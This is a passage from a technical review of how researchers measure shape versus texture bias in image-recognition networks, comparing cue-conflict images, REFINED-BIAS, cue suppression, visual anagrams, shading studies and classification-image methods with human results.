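A white background alone turned a strong preference for texture into a two-to-one preference for shape. When the researchers faded the background in steps, the preference for texture fell in proportion. Shrinking the object had a similar effect. Their explanation is that halving an object's width and height leaves half the length of its contours but only a quarter of its textured area.

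A white background also makes the outline stand out, so it strengthens the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. But the outline stands out less against the landscape background, and answers still matched the shape slightly more often than the texture.

These results seem to clash with those from the cruder conflict images that Geirhos and colleagues made by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs, where networks still favoured texture. Wolff and Wolff point out that a cut-out loses the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, while style transfer keeps many of them, so the cut-outs contain less shape information than the style-transfer images.

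In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Alexa Tartaglini, Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake also faded the background, but they took their measure from research on children. With children, an experimenter gives an object a made-up name and asks which of two other objects has the same name, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. With a network, they compared the numbers in its second-to-last layer for three pictures and counted the match closer to the first picture as the network's choice. This produces a choice on every trial, so they didn't have to discard any.

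ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials with the textured background at full strength, but with a white background it chose shape slightly more often than texture. A vision transformer, the vision-language model CLIP and a network trained on video from a small child's head camera all chose shape in 70–80% of trials. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, did so almost every time.

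An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly favoured shape, which casts doubt on the measure. The two pictures with the same shape overlapped almost pixel for pixel, so a network could match them without recognising anything. The researchers then repeated the test with unfamiliar shapes in random positions. The untrained ResNet-50 now performed at chance, and the trained one chose shape more often than chance. But some models went back to preferring texture when the objects were large. The change of measure doesn't explain the main result, because the original classification procedure gave a very similar pattern for the networks trained with labels.

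In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that removing the background texture from the conflict images consistently and substantially increased shape bias across 86 models. The increase was about as large as the one from training a network on repainted pictures.

This fault threatens the general claim that CNNs prefer texture. A shape bias of 50% means "no preference" only if the two cues are equally strong, and nobody had matched their strength. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) suggests a better baseline, which is how much an ideal classifier would rely on each cue, given how well each one predicts the answer. By that standard, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger of two coloured objects, even when the larger one predicted the answer less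 reliably. Researchers can calculate the ideal for artificial pictures like these, but not for conflict images such as a cat with elephant skin.

The difference between people and networks survives. Both saw the same pictures, with texture filling the background, and people still named the shape.

### Shapes inside the textures

The conflict images also don't separate the two cues cleanly. The "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may be using the shape of those bottles. Style transfer can also copy parts of shapes, because it reproduces whichever filter responses occur together, and some filters respond to pieces of contour.

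*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows conflict images in which outlines from the texture photograph are still visible. It also compares, class by class, networks' accuracy on each cue in the conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain only shape. If style transfer had separated the cues, accuracy on the shape cue would have correlated with accuracy on both kinds of picture, and accuracy on the texture cue with neither. Instead, accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on the line drawings but not the silhouettes, and accuracy on the texture cue also showed some correlation with accuracy on the shape-only pictures.

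This suggests that "shape" in the conflict images mostly means local shape. Wen, Li and colleagues tested global shape directly in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023). They showed a photograph and two scrambled versions that kept its local patterns but not its layout, and asked which of the three was the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time. People were right 85.5% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which had the highest shape bias of the models compared, scored only 52.6%.

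Doshi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion using visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. In one arrangement the patches form a wolf, and in another an elephant, so a model has to use the arrangement to name both. Training on repainted pictures raised models' shape bias a lot but hardly improved their scores on the anagrams.

There is therefore still evidence that training can change a network's preference, but not that the retrained network recognises objects by their overall shape. "Texture" may also be the wrong word for what CNNs rely on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The broader claim that CNNs depend heavily on local information is safer, because the results from BagNets and scrambled photographs support it and don't depend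 on conflict images.

### A high shape bias can come from weak texture recognition

The shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so it measures which cue a model prefers but not how sensitive the model is to either one. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias, 80%, as a model that gives 80% shape answers and 20% texture answers.

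A model's shape bias can therefore rise without any improvement in its use of shape. If the second model's texture answers fell from 20% to 5% and its shape answers stayed at 80%, its shape bias would rise from 80% to 94%. Shape bias can rise even when shape answers fall, as long as texture answers fall by a larger proportion. This happened when Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects in their experiment from 50% to 25%. Shape answers fell from 50% of the images to 38% and texture answers from 7% to 5%, so the shape bias rose slightly.

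It can also happen when someone changes the model. Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several ResNets from 32 bits each to 2, as engineers do to make networks smaller and faster. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell, but their shape bias rose. On new test images that Kim and colleagues made, the networks' sensitivity to both cues fell.

This fault affects comparisons between models and claims that a new training method has taught a network to use shape. It doesn't change which cue a particular network followed more often. The ordinary ResNet-50 still chose texture more often than shape on the original images.

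### Sixteen possible answers instead of a thousand

The conflict test ignores ImageNet classes outside its 16 categories, which can change the answer it records for a network. Kim and colleagues describe a network whose top three guesses for a picture of a cat are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. Rabbit isn't one of the 16 categories, so the test discards it and records "cat". The test then counts the network as having recognised the cat's shape, although its first guess was wrong.

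Ordinary CNNs have a similar shape bias whether their answers are restricted or can be any of the 1,000 classes. Kim and colleagues scored 14 CNNs of different designs both ways, and no score changed by more than seven percentage points. ResNet-50 scored 22% with restricted answers and a little under 20% with all 1,000 classes. The difference can be larger for networks that have had adversarial training (training on adversarial images). A ResNet-50 given one of the strongest versions of this training scored 74% with restricted answers and 90% with all classes.

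There is also a good reason to restrict the network to 16 categories: people had only 16 icons to choose from, and Firestone's rule is to give people and networks the same limits. The fault matters more for claims about what a network would answer in ordinary use, and it barely affects the original finding about standard CNNs.

### REFINED-BIAS and the mean reciprocal rank

Kim and colleagues designed a replacement test, called REFINED-BIAS, to deal with all four faults. It never combines two cues in one picture. Its 20 categories are based on ImageNet classes. They chose ten for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten for their distinctive textures, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each category, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web, for a total of 6,000.

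To make a shape picture, a program finds the object, blurs its surface to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches of four different sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranges them. The researchers then checked the pictures by hand. Leaving out this check didn't change their conclusions.

The score uses all 1,000 classes. For each picture, the network ranks the classes from most to least likely, and the score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct one. The average over all the pictures is the mean reciprocal rank:

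sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) ÷ N

where rᵢ is the rank of the correct class for picture i and N is the number of pictures. Suppose a network sees three line drawings of hourglasses and ranks "hourglass" first, second and tenth. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.53. If it had ranked "hourglass" first, 100th and 100th, its sensitivity would be 0.34. Ordinary accuracy would be one in three both times and would miss the near success on the second drawing.

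Kim and colleagues calculate separate sensitivities for shape and texture, as well as a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

### What people could recognise

Kim and colleagues showed the new pictures to 66 people and the old conflict images to 22 others. The second group had to name both the shape and the texture in each image. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

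| | New images | Old conflict images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape: correct answers | 99% | 78% |
| Shape: agreement | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Texture: correct answers | 87% | 42% |
| Texture: agreement | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The new pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but this doesn't show how much of the old difficulty came from style transfer, because they also have no competing cue and the researchers had picked categories that are easy to recognise. The researchers recruited people from around their laboratory, who passed the survey on to friends, and everyone took it online without the controls of the original experiment.

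The 42% still matters for the original finding. Geirhos and colleagues' observers named 90% of the textures when they saw them alone, so textures seem to become much harder for people to name once style transfer puts them on another object. People's shape bias of 95.9% may therefore be partly due to not recognising the textures, which could also explain why they kept choosing shape when the experimenters told them to answer by texture. People and networks still behaved differently on the same pictures, but this may be partly because they differ in how well they recognise textures, and not only in which cue they prefer.

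### How the rankings change

The table uses Kim and colleagues' measurements. The last column follows from the two sensitivities.

| Network | Old shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
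| ResNet-50, photographs and repainted pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| ResNet-50, longer training on distorted and blended pictures | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

By the old shape-bias score, AlexNet relied on shape more than VGG-16 did, but VGG-16 is much better at recognising shape and somewhat better at recognising texture. Strong adversarial training raised ResNet-50's score from 22% to 74% but made the model less sensitive to both shape and texture. Longer training on distorted and blended pictures made it much more sensitive to shape but slightly lowered its score.

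Adding repainted pictures to the training did increase sensitivity to shape, from 0.56 to 0.73. The network may have become better at using contours but not at using the overall arrangement of an object. Since a line drawing contains both, that would be consistent with this increase and with the poor results on Wen and colleagues' test and on the anagrams.

Kim and colleagues validate their test mainly by checking its results against their expectations. They expected methods that disturb texture to raise shape preference and adversarial training to have no effect, and they found both. This is rather circular, especially for adversarial training, because earlier researchers had found that it makes CNNs rely more on shape. The BagNet in the table is a better check. It can't combine information across more than nine pixels, so it should do very badly on line drawings, and it does.

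### Does the new test still measure preference?

REFINED-BIAS improves on earlier tests by measuring sensitivity well. But the two cues never compete in it, which casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' claim that it also measures preference, and does so more precisely than before.

A test that presents shape and texture separately can't detect how strongly people favour shape when the two conflict. If accuracy stands in for sensitivity, people's shape preference is 99 ÷ (99 + 87), or 53%, which is almost neutral. Yet when the cues conflicted, people nearly always chose shape.

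The new preference score also depends on the choice of categories, because the shape and texture pictures come from different categories. A network might score higher for shape just because hourglasses are easier to recognise than dishrags. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, the shape-focused training methods no longer had a statistically significant effect, but adversarial training did.

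Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, avoid this problem by making both versions from the same photographs, in the original 16 categories. For the shape version, they smooth away the surface detail but keep the edges. For the texture version, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a random piece of the photograph. A ResNet-101 classified 33% of the shape versions and 85% of the texture versions correctly. In Kim and colleagues' test, a ResNet-101 was more sensitive to shape (0.66) than to texture (0.53). The two tests differ in their scoring, their categories and how they make the pictures, so the reversal has several possible causes. It also suggests that the even balance REFINED-BIAS finds in ResNet-50 may depend as much on the test as on the network.

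Heinert and colleagues' test doesn't put the cues in conflict either, but it ranked 43 models in nearly the same order as the original shape-bias score, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical order. Most of these models differed in design, whereas Kim and colleagues found some of their largest disagreements with the original score among ResNet-50s that differed only in training. The original score may therefore be a reasonable guide to which kinds of model rely more on shape, even though its percentages depend heavily on the pictures used.

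## Removing one cue at a time

The conflict test makes two cues compete, and REFINED-BIAS, the test from Kim and colleagues, shows each cue alone. Another method measures reliance on a cue by weakening it in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues used this method, which they call suppression, to argue that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that the conflict test had been misleading about them.

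They repeat the complaints about textured backgrounds and leftover outlines, and add some of their own. The conflict test leaves out colour. A cue can also determine the network's answer to a conflict image because it is conspicuous, even if the network doesn't need it in ordinary photographs. People in the original experiment answered by clicking silhouette icons of each category, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead, but their study contained no conflict images, so they can't tell how much the icons mattered.

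### Smoothing the fur and shuffling the squares

They used a bilateral filter to weaken texture. Like ordinary blurring, it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but it gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. Fur and brickwork smooth out while strong edges stay fairly sharp.

The researchers weakened shape by cutting the picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 3-by-3 grid has squares about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these leaves many parts of the object whole but destroys their arrangement, so the researchers count it as removing global shape. A 6-by-6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide and cuts through the parts as well, which they count as removing local shape. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

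They checked the methods on 800 ImageNet photographs. Their texture score averages how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture consists of fine detail. Their shape score measures how well the edges still match those of the original. An unchanged picture scores 1 on both.

| Method | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
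| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating the squares of a 6-by-6 grid | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter is the best compromise among the smoothing methods, because the ones that remove more texture also damage shape. But it still leaves about half the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. If a network loses more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing, that may be because shuffling removes more of the cue it targets. This difference in strength doesn't affect comparisons between people and networks, since both get the same pictures.

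The filter also spares some textures more than others. A zebra's stripes are a texture made of strong edges, so they should mostly survive.

### What people and networks lost

Twenty people took part. The researchers used 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories and made five versions of each photograph: the original, one for each grid, one smoothed and one grey. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled dog because they had already seen it whole. The timing and the mask were the same as in the earlier experiments. People could also click "not clear".

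The score is relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened ÷ accuracy on the original pictures

A network that gets 90% of the originals right and 72% of the smoothed versions has a relative accuracy of 0.80.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
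| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The modern training lasts much longer and alters the pictures more heavily. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on 400 million images paired with text.

The standard ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy when the researchers weakened local shape, but only 20% when they weakened texture. This is their main evidence that CNNs rely on local shape, but it is less decisive than it looks because the two treatments were not equally strong.

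The texture column is safer to interpret, and it partly supports the older view. With smoothed images, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard network lost 20%, so the network relied far more than people did on texture, or at least on fine detail. Modern training reduced all the accuracy losses without a change of architecture, and CLIP came within about three percentage points of people on every measure.

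The scoring was a little stricter for the networks than for people. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the correct category a probability above 0.5, while people just had to pick that category. When the researchers accepted the network's best guess instead, the standard ResNet-50's score for local shape rose from 0.28 to 0.36. The score of ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, rose from 0.65 to 0.75, almost the same as people's. The general pattern across the cues stayed the same.

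### Skin, blood cells and farmland

Burgert and colleagues also trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of five collections of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. These collections have different numbers of classes, so some are easier to guess than others. The researchers adjusted for this by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both parts of the ratio:

relative accuracy = (accuracy with the cue weakened − guessing) ÷ (original accuracy − guessing)

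Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical collections. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing moderately reduced performance on tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin or retinas.

The satellite networks relied much more on texture. Smoothing and removing colour each caused substantial losses on all five collections. Shuffling did less harm than it did with photographs of objects, probably because a field of crops still looks like a field with its squares rearranged. Texture is a reasonable intended cue for farmland, so relying on it isn't a fault in itself.

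Removing texture or colour from satellite images hurt performance up to 20% less when the researchers started with networks already trained on ImageNet.

### Preferring a cue without needing it

Suppose a network classifies images by texture when there is any and by shape otherwise, and never misreads either cue. It classifies 100 ordinary photographs correctly. When all the texture is removed, it uses shape and still gets all 100 right, so its relative accuracy is 1.00 and it appears not to rely on texture at all. But on 100 conflict images, it chooses the texture's class every time, so its shape bias is 0%.

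The table compares this network with three others.

| Rule | Relative accuracy without texture | Relative accuracy without shape | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture first, shape as a fallback | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Shape first, texture as a fallback | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Texture only | that of guessing | 1.00 | 0% |
| Shape only | 1.00 | that of guessing | 100% |

Removing one cue at a time can't distinguish the two networks that can use either cue, even though they give opposite answers whenever the cues conflict. The conflict test separates those two, but it can't distinguish the network that relies more on texture from the one that can use only texture.

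So the results from Burgert and colleagues don't contradict those from Geirhos and colleagues. A ResNet-50 can choose texture in 78% of its counted answers to conflict images and still keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is weakened, because it can use other cues. People resemble the network that puts shape first. They can name most textures, but they lose almost no accuracy when texture is weakened, and they choose shape when the two disagree. Burgert and colleagues themselves distinguish preference from reliance, but their title's claim that CNNs "are not biased towards texture" goes beyond what they measured.

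The difference matters in practice because a cue can be missing or misleading. A picture of a cow on a plain white background tests whether a model needs the grass to recognize the cow. Putting the cow in front of a coral reef tests whether the model follows a misleading background, and a model can pass the first test but fail this one.

### Seams and easy pictures

Shuffling also adds straight seams where the squares meet. To see how much these seams matter, Burgert and colleagues copied them from shuffled pictures and drew them over the originals. The figures below are relative accuracies.

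| | 4-by-4 grid: seams only | 4-by-4 grid: shuffled | 8-by-8 grid: seams only | 8-by-8 grid: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the seams don't fully explain the losses from shuffling. But with the finer grid, the seams alone caused about half of the loss for the standard ResNet-50 and two-thirds for the ResNet-50 with modern training. Some of this is still damage to local shape, since lines drawn across an object interrupt its contours. The rest probably occurs because the grid is unfamiliar to the models.

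Shuffling small squares of an image breaks up texture as well as shape. In a 6-by-6 grid, only about one in forty of the possible 33-pixel patches lies entirely inside a single square. BagNet-33 uses no patches larger than this, so nearly every patch it processes would contain a seam. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that leaves no grid of seams, VGG-16 kept almost nine-tenths of its accuracy. VGG-16 is a different network, but the contrast suggests that a large loss of accuracy from shuffling doesn't necessarily mean a network relies heavily on shape.

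The seams also make it harder to interpret the good results from modern training, which includes pasting rectangles from one picture into another. Networks trained this way have already seen many abrupt straight edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of overlap may have helped some of the models.

The choice of photographs probably made the networks look less reliant on texture. The researchers mostly picked those a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. These pictures tend to contain plenty of evidence, so a network can still classify them when some of it is removed. Without this selection, across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, smoothing reduced a ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 0.62 on average, compared with 0.80 on the selected pictures. Shuffling reduced it to 0.24, compared with 0.28.

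The finer classes may explain part of the extra loss from smoothing, because fur matters more for telling two terriers apart than for telling a dog from a clock. Shuffling still did more damage than smoothing in 88% of the classes. The exceptions make sense, as the classes that relied least on local shape included corn, guacamole, stone walls and zebras.

### Stripes, dots and the case for texture

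In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues the opposite, that CNNs put texture before global shape and that no amount of extra data will fix this without new architectures. He objects that the conflict images put texture in the background and that suppression never fully removes a cue. His own experiment, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, runs both kinds of test on pictures simple enough to avoid most of these problems.

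Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels and shows either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. The size and position vary at random, so neither gives the answer away. Shape and texture always agree in the 5,000 training pictures, and a network can get them all right by using either one. Kayyam trained several small networks from scratch and tested them on four kinds of picture:

- objects with their usual texture
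- objects with the textures swapped, such as a square filled with dots
- texture alone, filling the whole picture
- shape alone, without stripes or dots

All the networks did almost perfectly when the shape and texture cues matched. When the textures were swapped, accuracy collapsed because the networks relied on texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two tests gave the same result.

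The design partly explains the second of these results. In the texture-only pictures, the stripes or dots fill the whole frame, so these pictures contain more texture than the training pictures did, while the shape-only pictures contain no more shape.

The conflict result is harder to dismiss because the texture stays inside the object. But nobody matched the strength of the two cues, and Wolff and Wolff had found, using similar artificial pictures, that a network's preference depends on how many pixels each cue covers.

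Larger networks trained on ImageNet show a weaker preference when texture stays inside the object. This design goes back to Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled 40 silhouettes with textures from other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. The network gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class in 23 of the 40 pictures. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The network's first guess matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and neither in the rest.

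Two other results support this. Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 66% with a white background, and a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the unshaded pictures from Cutler and colleagues. Kayyam shows that a network can strongly prefer texture even when shape is just as reliable, but these results suggest that his stripes and dots exaggerate how strongly an ordinary ImageNet network prefers texture.

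His explanation is less convincing. He blames convolution, which processes small regions, and pooling, a step in many CNNs that discards exact positions. But one of his comparison networks was fully connected and had neither, and it also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Hermann and colleagues had also found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, and that architecture has only a small effect.

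Kayyam shifted the preference by changing the architecture. A CNN in which fewer units could be active at once did better when shape was the only cue and when cues conflicted. It did no better on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs rely on local shape. The abstract of Kayyam's paper, *Position*, attributes most of the evidence for shape bias to "reliance on local fragments". Both mean that the networks use short stretches of contour, but only Burgert and colleagues count this as using shape. The real dispute is whether better training is enough to teach a network global shape, and neither experiment tests that well. The 3-by-3 shuffle comes closest, but its large squares often leave a head or a wheel intact, and that may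 be all a network needs.

### A camel in the wrong order

Baker and colleagues tested local and global shape separately. They first used plain black silhouettes, and VGG-19's top five predictions included the correct class for 20 out of 40. The number fell to 7 when the same silhouettes were white on black, and to 9 when they were red on white. The outlines were identical, so the network's success depended on more than shape.

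They then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and altered them in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which keeps most of the local contours but destroys the overall shape. In the other they gave the outline a sawtooth edge, which disrupts the local contours but leaves the overall shape intact. Ten people viewed each set for one second per picture and wrote down what they saw.

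| | VGG-19: correct class in its five best guesses | People: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The reversal fits the idea that VGG-19 relies on pieces of contour, largely regardless of where they are. Even its one error was close, because it classified the rearranged shirt as a "sweatshirt".

The experiment is small, though, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the network had five guesses and people had one. People may also have recognised the pieces of a violin without considering them a violin, and one person wrote about seeing pieces of a broken guitar. The sawtooth edge is ambiguous as well, because VGG-19 often classified those pictures as poodles and other curly-haired dogs and so may have treated the teeth as a texture.

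### Two animals from the same pieces

The visual anagrams from Doshi and colleagues are a larger and cleaner test of global shape. The researchers made them with an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the program computes one correction that makes the picture look more like a wolf, and another that makes it look more like an elephant when its 16 squares are rearranged. It then combines the two corrections.

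There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right ÷ all pairs

A model that considered each square separately and ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same answer, so it could never get both right and would score 0. Random guessing would score (1/9) × (1/9), or 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a model gets worse at recognising texture.

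| Model | Configural shape score |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 78% |

People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose from nine icons. The best models came close to their score. The models ranked in almost the same order on a later set of 1,440 pairs.

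The two versions of ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%, but one scores more than three times as high as the other on the anagrams. Shape bias predicts the configural score better than accuracy does, but still only roughly. It accounted for about 41% of the variation in that score across 86 models.

A model might recognise an animal in the anagrams without using the whole animal, just from the new contours that form where two squares meet. The BagNets' low scores make this unlikely for patches of up to 33 pixels. But the squares are 64 pixels wide, so a model that combined two or three neighbouring squares could perhaps recognise the animal from a complete head alone.

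Doshi and colleagues therefore restricted which patches in DINOv2 could exchange information. The anagram score fell sharply when patches in a middle layer could use only their close neighbours, but it hardly changed when they could use only more distant patches. DINOv2 evidently compares distant parts of the picture. Other researchers use noise or cover up regions to find where in an image a model gets its evidence.

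The anagrams also bear on the dispute between Kayyam and Burgert and colleagues. The highest scores all came from transformers, which fits Kayyam's suspicion of convolution. But the models that scored 24% and 78% had the same basic design, so the difference came from training. Architecture also mattered among the transformers, since versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the distance between patches as well as each patch's position scored between 39% and 53%. Better training can produce a model that uses global shape, but it is still unknown whether it can do so in an ordinary CNN.

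Models with higher configural scores also tend to depend less on the background. The configural score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of whether models rely on the object or its surroundings, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. The anagrams may therefore be more informative than shape bias about whether a model recognises cows by the grass. However, this is only a correlation, and the models differ in many other ways, including how much data they learned from.

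### Shading as a clue to depth

Silhouettes and line drawings omit part of an object's shape because they leave out shading, which shows which surfaces bulge or recede. Cutler and colleagues worked from computer models of objects, so they could add or remove shading. They rendered 100 models from 12 directions each and made two versions of every retextured picture, one with shading and one without.

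Shading made the networks rely more on shape. Across five networks, the share of pictures classified by shape rose from 35% to 46%, and the share classified by texture fell from 27% to 19%. For the standard ResNet-50, texture's share of the counted answers fell from 44% to 31%. Some of the preference for texture in earlier experiments may therefore have come from pictures that were missing part of the shape. Shading also helped students who were asked to name the shape, but their accuracy rose only from 87% to 92%.

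The researchers then asked how observers used the shading. If an observer uses it to work out an object's three-dimensional form, it should help most with unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, where the outline gives little information. But if the observer treats shading as just another surface pattern, it should help most with familiar views, which resemble pictures the observer has seen before.

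| | Familiar views | Unusual views |
|---|---|---|
| People without shading | 95% | 85% |
| People with shading | 95% | 94% |
| Networks' average gain from shading | 12 points | 8 points |

Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to infer depth and networks don't. The networks' results fit the surface-pattern explanation, but the human results are weaker evidence because people already got 95% of the familiar views right without shading and had little room to improve.

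The last part of the study shows again how much information about shape a network can contain without using it. The researchers retrained only the final layer of the vision transformer ViT to name the shapes in the shaded pictures. The network's accuracy on them rose from 62% to 98%. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so they must already have contained most of the necessary information. But the test used the same 100 objects as the training, so the network may have learned to recognise those particular elephants and mugs without getting much better at recognising elephants and mugs in general.

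## Finding the image regions and spatial frequencies that matter

Every test so far started from a named cue, usually shape or texture, and used pictures in which that cue was missing, isolated or misleading. Such tests can miss cues the tester didn't think of, such as the grass behind a cow. Psychophysics also has methods that don't need a named cue. The experimenter disturbs pictures at random or step by step, records which disturbances change the observer's answers, and infers which parts of the picture, or which levels of detail, the observer was using.

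### Averaging the noise

To make a classification image, an experimenter shows an observer one of two pictures, X or Y, with random noise added, and asks which it is. On some trials the noise happens to brighten places that make the picture look more like X, which pushes the observer towards that answer. The experimenter sorts the noise patterns by picture and answer, averages each group, and combines the averages. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, give the formula:

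C = [N(X→X) + N(Y→X)] − [N(X→Y) + N(Y→Y)]

Here N(Y→X) is the average noise on trials where the picture was Y and the answer was X.

Suppose the pictures are two squares wide and two squares high. The top two squares are slightly brighter in the "day" picture than in the "night" picture, and the bottom two are the same in both. One observer adds up the brightness of the two left-hand squares, ignores the other two, and is right 75% of the time. After many trials, the average noise in each square might look like this:

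| Square | Differs between day and night? | Day, answered "day" | Night, answered "day" | Day, answered "night" | Night, answered "night" | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Top right | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | no | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Bottom right | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are larger for mistakes because it takes more misleading noise to cause one. The last column shows that the observer uses the two left-hand squares, including one that contains no information about the answer. The experimenter didn't have to suspect that square beforehand to discover that the observer uses it.

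In a 2000 experiment, Jason Gold and colleagues showed people four discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed so that the cuts looked like the corners of a square. People see the square's edges continue across the blank gaps between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and the observers had to say which it was. The fat and thin versions differ only along the edges of the cuts, but the classification images showed that people also used the blank gaps, where the edges were only imagined.

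The formula is exact for a linear observer, which multiplies the brightness of each point by a fixed weight, adds up the results plus some internal noise, and compares the total with a threshold. For such an observer, C is on average proportional to the weights. People roughly fit this description in simple tasks. But an observer who looks for a cat's ear anywhere in the picture has no fixed weights. Ear-like patches of noise would affect the answers from many positions, so averaging would blur them until they disappeared.

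Deep networks aren't linear either, but researchers have tried the method on them. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), the recovered pattern faded but kept its general appearance as the noise grew stronger. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes the ideal result as a decision rule that separates the two classes and makes the same mistakes as the observer.

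### Looking through holes

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a method that hides most of the picture instead of adding noise. The observer sees the picture through a grey mask with small, soft-edged holes in random places. For each location, the experimenter calculates:

usefulness = correct trials on which the location was visible ÷ all trials on which it was visible

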